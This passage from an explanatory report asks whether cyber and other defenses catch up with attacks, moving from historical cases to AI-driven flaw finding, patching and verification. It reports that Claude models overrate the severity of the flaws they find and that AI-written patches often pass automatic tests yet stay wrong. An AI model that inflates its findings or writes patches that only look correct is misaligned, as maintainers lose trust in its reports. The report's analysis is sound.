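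The bombers then came at night, when fighter pilots could not see them. Night equipment had been given lower priority because there were too few researchers to work on everything at once, a choice the official history defends. A night fighter's own radar had a range of no more than about three and a half miles, according to a later despatch in The Gazette, so a controller on the ground first had to guide the pilot close to a bomber. RAF Museum's *RADAR* describes the early night fighters as largely ineffectual. Between September 1940 and May 1941 the raids killed 41,480 British civilians, by the count in *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. I)*. Collier judges that the night raids never came close to deciding the war. By that measure the defense had some success, but it did not keep harm from rising.

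*A Summing-Up*, the history's last chapter, says home defenses peaked only around the end of 1942. In 1944 Germany turned to flying bombs, which the defenders largely beat, and then to long-range rockets, which a despatch in The Gazette calls "difficult to counter". More than a thousand rockets struck Britain before Allied troops ended the attacks by occupying the launch sites. Taxpayers paid for the whole defensive effort before and during the war.

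### The Windows worms and Service Pack 2

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, although Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it used six months earlier. In August a second worm, Blaster, appeared 26 days after the patch for its flaw, and Microsoft later counted at least 8 million infected computers. When the Sasser worm appeared the following spring, users had had only 17 days to install the patch.

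Microsoft had already built part of the defense. Windows XP, released in 2001, included a firewall, which blocks unrequested connections from outside, but Microsoft left it off by default and most people never found the setting. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned the firewall on by default, pressed users to accept automatic updates, and closed off some of the internal services that worms had been reaching.

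Service Pack 2 worked well against this kind of attack. The Zotob worm of August 2005 mostly hit the older Windows 2000, because attackers needed a valid login to exploit the same flaw remotely on an XP computer with Service Pack 2. The update came out about a year after Blaster, and users took months more to install it. Microsoft paid for most of the work and delayed its next version of Windows to do it. Other companies had to repair programs that the new firewall broke.

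Attackers moved to email attachments, web pages and programs that gave them quiet remote control of a computer. Microsoft reported in 2006 that its removal tool had cleaned 5.7 million computers over 15 months and had found at least one such program on 62 percent of them. Worms also came back. Conficker appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of computers, partly through networks that lacked a recent patch and partly through USB drives.

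The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this episode as part of a longer pattern. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, organizations connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them, partly because new features are easy to demonstrate and security is hard to measure. Secure programming practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance developed only after large incidents. On that account, the worms helped bring about these defenses, but only after causing costly damage.

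### WannaCry

On May 12, 2017, a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files around the world and demanding money to restore them. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited 59 days earlier. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reports in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospital, ambulance and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS). WannaCry locked devices at 34 of these trusts. The other 46 had no reported infection but were disrupted, in many cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. The often-quoted figure of 81 trusts, as in HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*, comes from the report's first edition.

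The NHS canceled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The Department of Health later put the cost at £92 million, most of it for restoring computer systems.

NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had alerted the trusts to the patch on March 17 and April 28. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 and needed only that patch. Only about 5 percent of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Some medical equipment, such as certain MRI scanners, was harder to fix because hospitals could not update the software themselves and depended on the manufacturers, whose support was often poor.

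No national body knew who had acted on the alerts. The Department of Health had no formal way to check, and NHS Digital could not order a trust to fix anything. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The auditors found no clear link between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership, though infected trusts tended to be large. Mergers had left some of them with many versions of Windows to maintain.

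A security researcher stopped the worm that same evening by registering a web address that the worm checked before locking a computer. The NHS then began requiring trusts to confirm that they had installed the patch, and by Sunday evening 44 percent of general practices had installed it. Many organizations that had left the patch uninstalled for 59 days installed it over a weekend once they had to report on it. However, staff had to work overtime and other work stopped during the emergency effort.

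Attackers used the same Windows flaw again within weeks, in the NotPetya attack of June 2017. Ransom gangs have since favored slower intrusions into chosen targets, including suppliers. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, led two trusts to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. Patching all of the hospitals' own computers would not have prevented the attack.

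### Payment-card chips

The data on a payment card's magnetic stripe stays the same from one purchase to the next, so a copied stripe works as well as the original. A chip uses a secret key stored inside it to compute a new code for each purchase, so a thief who records one code can't use it for the next. The bank can verify the code and no longer has to judge whether a card looks genuine.

French banks had put chips on their cards by the early 1990s. Britain introduced chips with personal identification numbers between 2003 and 2006, and the United States began adopting chips widely only around 2015, more than twenty years after France had shown that the defense worked. In both Britain and the United States, a "liability shift" sped up adoption. Under this card-network rule, whichever party had not adopted chips, the bank or the shop, bore the loss from a counterfeit card. The rule took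 effect in Britain in January 2005 and for most American shops in October 2015.

The British banks' payments association, APACS, published these annual losses on British cards, in millions of pounds:

| Year | In British shops | Online, phone and mail order | Abroad | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 219 | 151 | 93 | 505 |
| 2006 | 72 | 213 | 117 | 427 |
| 2008 | 99 | 328 | 230 | 610 |

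The columns overlap, because some online fraud also took place abroad. Fraud in British shops fell by two thirds in two years. Criminals kept copying the magnetic stripes still on the cards and used the copies in countries whose shops had no chip readers. They also made remote purchases, which didn't use the chip. By 2008 total losses were higher than before the change.

Some of that increase would have happened anyway, since online shopping was growing even faster than online fraud. Total losses then fell to about £341 million in 2011, as more countries adopted chips and banks improved their checks on online payments. The Federal Reserve found a similar change in the United States, where in-person card fraud dropped from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud grew from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

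Banks and shops paid for the new cards and terminals and presumably passed much of the cost on to customers. Defense caught up with counterfeit cards in shops, but British banks took several more years to catch up with card fraud as a whole. Some thieves have abandoned card fraud and instead persuade people to send them money, which cost British victims about £460 million in 2023.

### Spam filtering

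Commercial mass mailings began in earnest around 1994, and by mid-2003 they made up more than half of all email. A spammer paid almost nothing to send another million messages, so a few sales could cover the cost. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and earned spammers worldwide only about $200 million.

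Early filters looked for forbidden words, which spammers could simply misspell. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularized filters that learn from examples. Suppose that a word appears mostly in spam, so that 90 percent of the messages containing it are spam, and that the figure for another word is 80 percent. If the words occur independently, and spam and genuine mail are equally common overall, a message with both is spam with probability

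(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97

Two fairly weak clues that a message is spam combine into a strong one, and a real filter uses many more. When spammers change their wording, users mark the new messages as spam and the filter learns the new words.

Large mail providers had a further advantage because a report from one user could protect all the others. By 2015 Google stated that spam made up less than 0.1 percent of the average Gmail inbox, even though the security company Symantec estimated that about half of all email was still spam. The harm to readers had fallen even though the attack continued. Good filters arrived at the big providers roughly a decade after the first mass mailings, and the providers paid for them because a mailbox full of spam drives customers away. Owners of small mail servers fared worse, since they had less mail to learn from and their own messages were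 sometimes blocked.

Fraudsters responded by sending fewer and better messages. A payment request that appears to come from a company's director contains none of the usual spam words, and may come from a real account that a thief has taken over. The FBI received reports of $2.77 billion in losses from this kind of fraud in 2024. Filters ended the nuisance of spam for most people, but careful email fraud remains a serious problem.

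### Antibiotic resistance

Bacteria can adapt to a defense without planning to. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, while resistant ones survive, multiply and sometimes pass their resistance genes to other species. Using an antibiotic therefore makes it less effective over time, and overuse speeds this up. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless dosing would produce resistant microbes. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14 percent in 1946 to 59 percent in 1948. Methicillin, a drug designed to overcome this resistance, reached British patients around 1960, and doctors reported resistance to it in 1961.

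For some decades, new antibiotics arrived quickly enough to replace those that bacteria had become resistant to. The supply has since slowed, partly because doctors rightly keep a new antibiotic in reserve, so its maker sells little of it. The American company Achaogen won approval for one in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. The World Health Organization attributes 1.27 million deaths in 2019 directly to drug-resistant bacterial infections. Most of the harm from resistance falls on patients, and almost none on the doctors or farmers who use antibiotics unnecessarily.

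Hospitals have used hygiene to control resistant infections better than one might expect from the drug supply. After the government set English hospitals a target and made them report their cases, bloodstream infections with methicillin-resistant staphylococcus fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to 924 in 2012–13. Cleaning hands and equipment protects against both resistant and ordinary bacteria without breeding resistance to the drugs. But such gains have to be maintained. In the United States, deaths from resistant infections had been falling before 2020, but resistant infections that began in hospitals rose by at least 15 percent in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

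### Conditions that recur

| Case | Lag | What closed it | Who paid | Where attacks moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | None by day in 1940; the whole winter by night | Radar and fighter control | Taxpayers | Night raids, then rockets |
| Windows worms | About a year after Blaster, plus installation | Firewall on by default, automatic updates | Mostly Microsoft | Attachments, web pages, remote-control programs |
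| WannaCry | Patch already 59 days old | A researcher's lucky find, then enforced patching | The NHS and its patients | Chosen targets and suppliers |
| Card chips | Over 20 years in the United States | Chips and the liability rule | Banks and shops | Online and foreign purchases |
| Spam | Roughly a decade | Filters at large providers | Mail providers | Targeted fraud |
| Antibiotics | Still open | Hygiene, in part | Health systems and patients | Bacteria resistant to newer drugs |

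In the cases where defense caught up, an organization could act on behalf of many people. Microsoft changed a setting for everyone who took its update, mail providers filtered for all their users, and the British government built a single radar chain. Card networks could not install terminals themselves, but they could make it costly for shops not to install them. By contrast, NHS Digital could only send alerts to 236 trusts and could not ensure that the trusts read them.

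Those organizations also had a reason to act, because they lost money or customers when the defense failed or, in the British government's case, were responsible for the country's survival. And they could see whether the defense was working. Banks counted fraud by type, and users told mail providers about messages that got through. English hospitals cut their staphylococcus infections once they had to count them. Before WannaCry, by contrast, the Department of Health could not find out who had installed a patch.

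The timing of these defenses is less encouraging. Only the radar chain was ready before the attack it was meant to stop, and that took five and a half years of public funding and a good guess about where the danger lay. In the other cases, defenses were widely deployed after years of losses. Society could tolerate such losses from junk mail and stolen card numbers while it learned, but not from an engineered pandemic.

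Six cases chosen with their outcomes already known cannot show how often defense catches up. Successes such as radar are famous, and a different selection might have looked worse for defense. With so few cases, several other explanations would fit equally well. For instance, a central body could install most of the successful defenses without asking each user, and that may matter more than who bore the losses. The radar chain also needed good fighters and German mistakes to succeed.

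A few cases can still refute a general rule. Radar disproved the claim that attackers always get through, and the American delay in adopting chips disproved the claim that people adopt a good defense once it exists. Forecasting remains hard even for careful people. War on the Rocks notes that past attempts to predict shifts in the balance have often failed, and Baldwin's 1932 forecast was out of date within three years, though he reasoned well from what was known at the time. The conditions found here would deserve more confidence if they correctly predicted an outcome that is not yet known.

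## Finding software flaws before attackers do

In most of the cases where defense caught up, one organization could act on behalf of many people. This is also possible in software, because whoever maintains a program can repair it once for all its users. The maintainer is sometimes a large company, but often a handful of people working on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. One example is curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations.

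AI has made flaws in such programs much cheaper to find, but repairing one takes more people and more steps than finding it.

### From a suspected flaw to a released patch

Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to search open-source code and tracks the results on a public dashboard. A finding that goes through the full process passes six steps:

1. Candidate: an AI model examines the code and records a crash or a suspected weakness.
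2. Reproduction: a security researcher makes the fault happen again, to confirm that it is real. Anthropic pays outside security firms to do this.
3. Severity rating: the researcher judges how much damage an attacker could do, from low to critical.
4. Report: the researcher or Anthropic describes the flaw privately to the program's maintainer.
5. Fix: the maintainer checks the claim, forms a separate view of its severity, and writes and tests a patch.
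6. Release: the maintainer publishes a new version, often with an advisory explaining the flaw and a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog of vulnerabilities.

Someone who finds a software flaw conventionally keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes out before then. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the delay gives users time to update.

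Most of the maintainer's work comes in the fifth and sixth steps. Stenberg also has to correspond with the person who reported each flaw and work out when it entered the code, so that users know which versions are affected. In a guide he published alongside *Scrutinize our assessments*, he asks reporters for a short summary in their own words, a script that triggers the flaw, and a proposed patch. If they leave out the script, the maintainers have to write one.

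### A baseline from 2025

The US defense research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to learn whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the final worked. The organizers took about two dozen well-known open-source projects and planted flaws in them, mostly written by hand and modeled on real ones from the past. Seven teams had qualified out of 42. Each team's system ran unattended for about 143 hours, on a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for the use of AI models. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. A patch earned up to six points and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, with fewer points for later submissions.

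DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted. Zhang and colleagues later raised that count to 25, of which the systems patched 12.

Published success rates for the final differ because the organizers changed the number of planted flaws. In the slides for the awards ceremony, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, gave 70 planted flaws, so that the teams had found 77 percent and patched 61 percent. DARPA later corrected the number to 63, which raised the rates to 86 and 68 percent without any change in what the teams had done. (DARPA's article describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but it is a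 share of all those planted. The teams patched 80 percent of the ones they found.)

DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152, but in Carney's slides a task is any scoring success, including a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count, although much of that money was spent on several teams finding the same flaw. Even $5,000 is modest compared with a skilled researcher's salary.

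Zhang and colleagues found that the planted flaws were not especially hard to find. An ordinary fuzzing tool, given good conditions, found 34 of the 63. The winning team, Team Atlanta, owed much of its lead to a system that kept running after close competitors had stopped.

Patches were a bigger weakness. The researchers gave two simple AI agents a proof of each flaw and asked for a fix, and two people then read every patch that had passed the automatic tests. They rejected 38 percent of one agent's patches and 46 percent of the other's. Some patches stopped the crash and left its cause in place. One produced the wrong colors at the edges of images, which no test had looked for. The competitors' own systems ranged widely, from 23 percent accurate patches at one team to 84 percent at Team Atlanta. (One team scored 100 percent, partly because it submitted only patches that had passed strict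 filters.)

These results are now a baseline, because the teams relied on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models find many more flaws in real software. The patching results are more useful now as a warning about tests than as a measure of the models, because a newer model's patch can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release, so that they could search their own software for flaws. Within about a month, these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Those results are the easiest to follow because Anthropic publishes a count for each step.

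By May 22 the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6 percent to be real and agreed that 62.4 percent were high or critical. The 90.6 percent may not hold for the other 21,000 or so candidates, because the firms checked only flaws that the model had rated high or critical. The November figure covers all levels of severity and is slightly higher.

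*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, an email by Coopersmith (2026), records the dashboard's May totals for reports and patches. The table shows them beside the latest totals.

| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Real, as a share of those checked | 90.6% | 94.2% |
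| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched more than 500 flaws in those five months, but reports arrived much faster. The number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Maintainers have not necessarily ignored the seven in eight reports that have no known patch. Many reports are recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, leaving Anthropic to notice the change. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, so some of these describe flaws that do not exist. Anthropic nonetheless accepts that the low number of patches partly reflects "a genuine problem". In May it put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only patched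 flaws. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Findings are also delayed before they reach maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws that no maintainer would bother to fix, and Anthropic says others were held up by a lack of capacity. Roughly 28,000 more candidates had reached neither an outside firm nor a maintainer. If a fair share of these are real, Anthropic has found many flaws that maintainers don't know about. Attackers with a similar model could find some of them in the meantime.

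### How many of the findings matter

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. The dashboard reported 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. VulnCheck had noticed a similar mismatch in June, when the dashboard reported 88 advisories and the ledger showed 27 fixed flaws. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, which might explain part of the gap. Outsiders can't easily tell which number is right, but if the lower one was, maintainers were even further behind than the dashboard suggested.

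Garrity also counted 245 withdrawn findings, more than the ledger's fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt the high share of findings that Anthropic calls real. That inference is weak because Anthropic doesn't withdraw entries only when it retracts a finding. According to the glossary in *About this dashboard* (2026), it also withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known or if editing the details created a new entry.

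But the share is generous, because it includes flaws that others had already reported and real flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix, for example because nobody could reach the code in practice. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Anthropic describes the share as only a proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable. In November it also lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of one another.

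Garrity's more informative comparison covers findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The security firms' figure of 62.4 percent in May also suggests that Claude rates severity too high. The true gap could be wider, because maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, and maintainers seldom publish one for a report they dismiss. Overloaded maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first, and the ratings no longer help them choose when nearly everything is rated high.

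Stenberg's experience with curl shows how reports can look accurate to the sender but mostly trivial to the recipient. In May he received a Mythos analysis with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behavior that curl's documentation already explained. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", though he also wrote that AI tools in general are far better at finding security flaws than older analyzers. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl before the Mythos scan, so the easiest flaws were gone.

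In November a newer Anthropic service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* classifies five as low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 as bugs with no real security risk, and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backward, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports (91 percent) identified a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's own figure, but only 11 percent identified something an attacker could use, at least by the stricter standard that curl had recently adopted. Claude had rated 44 of the reports low severity and one medium, but even low was too high for most, and Stenberg concluded that the reports were "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

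These searches can find serious flaws. In September an Anthropic researcher using the same service reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They had to read a great many reports in 2026 and could not have known in advance that this one would matter so much more than the others.

A scan that finds few flaws doesn't prove that few exist. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a release, weeks after the Mythos scan, that fixed 18 flaws of low or medium severity, a record number for curl. Advisories normally concern code that users already have, so most of these flaws were probably in the version that Mythos scanned. This fits the view that a search by one model finds only some of a program's flaws.

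### Volunteers and owners

By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Until early 2026, Stenberg had complained mainly about worthless reports written with AI. Most of the newer reports are good, so they are harder to dismiss and take more of the team's time. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, wrote that his wife had started to worry about his hours and that he was concerned for his teammates.

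The maintainers then began to limit the work. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), they announced that they would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Since October 26, they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that outsiders will help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but writes that he sees no way to avoid it. Curl is only one project, and it is better organized than most, with some full-time developers.

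Companies that search their own code have fixed flaws much faster than open-source maintainers have. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Businesses using a security tool that Anthropic sells patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, using a model less capable than Mythos. Over a longer period, volunteers and other open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

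The comparison is not entirely fair, because Anthropic chose which successes to publicize and does not say how many flaws those businesses found but left open. Still, Anthropic's explanation for the difference is convincing. A company that owns the code can change it, whereas an outsider has to write a report, wait for a volunteer to read it and agree on a publication date. A company's engineers also know which parts of the program an attacker can reach, so they can discard a trivial finding in minutes.

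AI could also take over more of the maintainers' work, and the 45-minute patches of 2025 suggest that it will. So far it has saved curl's maintainers a modest amount of work. Stenberg found that some of the patches attached to the November reports were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to study a long report and write the fix by hand. When he described the episode, eleven of the 41 problems were still open. He also wants a person to approve every change to curl, with good reason, because many AI-written patches pass the tests but fail a careful reading. As long as maintainers insist on this, the number of people who can review patches will limit how many flaws they fix, however fast AI writes the patches.

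### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

Finding and fixing flaws removes them one at a time, and nobody can be sure whether any remain. Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must always or never do, and then proves mathematically that the code meets it. Kleppmann (2025) stresses in *Prediction* that such a proof also covers odd cases that nobody thought to test.

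Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space with room for 100 characters. If the name is longer, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and a skilled attacker may be able to use this to take control. A tester can try names of 10, 100 and 5,000 characters, but a proof covers names of every length by showing that the program always checks the length before copying. In the earlier model of attackers and defenders hunting for the same flaws, such a proof sets the number of flaws of that kind to zero, so an attacker gains nothing by searching harder for them.

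AI is well suited to proving software correct because nobody has to trust the model. A separate program, the proof checker, examines every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The labor required held verification back. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, so each already had small test programs that pass an input to the library and check for a crash. Claude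 had to prove that no input could cause one. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and concern the compiled code that a computer runs rather than the source code that programmers write.

The proofs cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes, far more than testing could check exhaustively. If each character can take 256 values, there are about 18 billion billion different inputs of just eight characters, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 500,000 years.

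Proofs that software will not crash are still narrow in scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the main limits of one set, in which Claude proved that 239 test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs do not cover library functions that none of these programs use. They also assume a simplified model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor that few phones or servers use. The same library compiled for an ordinary laptop is different machine code and would need its own proof.

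A program can also be insecure without crashing. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw, which the maintainers have since patched, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognize a bank's website. A library can accept a forged certificate without crashing, so a proof that it never crashes would not have ruled out this flaw. To rule it out, a proof would need a specification of which certificates the library should accept, which is much harder to write than "does not crash".

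*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes the verification of parts of a widely used compression library. Humans wrote and reviewed the specifications, and AI agents wrote the proofs. One 338-line function needed 183,268 lines of proof, more than a person could sensibly read. But a person can read the specification, where a mistake would otherwise go unnoticed.

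A proof also relies on software that nobody has proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a compression program that AI agents had written and verified. Over 105 million automated tests found no memory errors in the verified code, which is a good result for verification. But they found two flaws outside that code: a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on, and a way to crash a part of the program that the agents had never verified.

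The benefit also depends on how many of a program's flaws are memory errors. In 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities by November. Stenberg estimates that 14 of them, only 17 percent, would probably not have occurred in a memory-safe language, which prevents such errors automatically. But September's severe flaw was a memory error, so eliminating these errors would probably have reduced the danger by more than 17 percent.

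Finally, programs keep changing, and a proof about last month's code may not hold for this month's. Curl's developers make about eleven changes a day. In the autumn of 2026 somebody used AI agents to rewrite all of curl in Rust, a memory-safe language, for a reported $8,600. During the little over three weeks this took, the maintainers fixed about 200 bugs in the original, and the new version did not include those fixes. Verified code has the same problem, since each change may require redoing part of the proof. If AI can do that cheaply every day, proofs could become a routine part of releasing software. If not, they will suit small, stable libraries much better than a program like curl.

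## Installing fixes and catching intruders in time

A maintainer who releases a patch usually can't control when users install it. In the summer of 2026, BeyondTrust patched critical flaws in remote-access software that many hospitals use. It updated its cloud customers automatically because their copies run on machines it controls, but customers who run the software themselves had to install the patch. Nearly 2,000 of their systems were still exposed to the internet, according to Health-ISAC's *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws in Remote Access Software* (2026), a bulletin for the healthcare industry.

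An organization that patches too late may still catch an intruder before they do much harm. Whether it can patch or catch intruders in time depends on how fast attackers move, and AI agents are making some attackers very fast.

### How soon attacks begin

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, publishes a mean time to exploit, which is the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means the first known attack came, on average, before the patch.

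The average is easy to misread because a few long-running secret attacks can lower it a lot. Suppose that attackers used one flaw 60 days before its patch, another 19 days after and a third 20 days after. The mean is −7 days, yet users had almost three weeks to install two of the three patches. The average also depends on the share of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a patch exists. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant analyzed, 97 were zero-days and 41 were exploited only after a patch was available. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* suggests that one explanation is that investigators are getting better at noticing zero-days, which would lower the average even if attackers were no faster.

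The average also leaves out nearly all flaws, because nobody has seen attackers use them. *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, reports confirmed attacks on 0.8 percent of the severe flaws disclosed in 2025, though the number of attacked flaws rose from 71 to 146 in a year. Rapid7 measures speed as the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Both figures are greater than zero partly because the government adds a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack.

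Most of the fall in Mandiant's average came too early for AI agents to have caused it. The average had already dropped to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023 (SC Media, *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*), and it went below zero in 2024, when few attackers had agents that could do this work. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) states that Mandiant does not consider even 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions that year still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

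Patching is still useful even when the average is negative. Usually only a few attackers have a zero-day at first, and others start using it once the patch is public. At least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more attacked it afterward. When attackers first use a flaw after its patch is released, they are most likely to do so within a month. An organization that installs patches within days therefore avoids many of the attackers, even when it could not have avoided the first.

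### How long installation takes

Few organizations are that quick. For the 2026 edition of its yearly study of data breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organizations handled the flaws on the government's list, the most urgent ones to fix. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in attackers using AI to find flaws, so the surge cannot explain the decline.

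Growing workloads are a likelier cause. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the median organization had roughly 50 percent more of these flaws to deal with. An organization that once had 100 and fixed 38 would now have 150 and fix 39. By this rough arithmetic, defenders are fixing about as many flaws as before, from a much longer list. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied Verizon's study with more than a billion repair records.

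In the earlier model of attackers and defenders searching for the same flaws, the number of usable flaws never declines if defenders fix half or less of what they find. The 26 percent rate is well below that, but it somewhat understates defenders' progress because Verizon counts only full repairs. A company that has patched 95 of its 100 affected computers doesn't count, even though it is much safer than one that has patched none.

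Figures for hospitals vary widely because they measure different things. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, an official of the US health research agency ARPA-H puts the average time to patch in healthcare at 491 days, without explaining how it was measured. Cobalt, a company that tests its clients' defenses by attacking them, reports in *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* that the median time to fix a serious flaw is 58 days, but that healthcare needed 244 days to fix half of them.

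Cobalt's two numbers are consistent because the median fix time covers only the flaws that were eventually fixed, 57.4 percent of the total. Healthcare organizations had fixed half of those by day 58, or about 29 percent of all the serious flaws. Transportation companies fixed half of theirs in 43 days. Organizations that pay for such tests probably care more about security than most, so the typical hospital may well be slower.

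HIT Consultant (2026) explains that hospitals are slow to install fixes because the work competes with patient care and has to wait for scheduled maintenance. It also reports that 96 percent of hospitals run outdated operating systems or other software that has known flaws and that its maker no longer supports. Some of those flaws will never get a patch, so a faster repair team would not help with those.

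### The PaperCut campaign

On August 27, 2026, PaperCut released an emergency patch for flaws in its print-management software that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began preparing to use AI to exploit the same flaws. GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic, followed the campaign. The attacker directed hundreds of AI agents running on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so no single company could have cut the attacker off.

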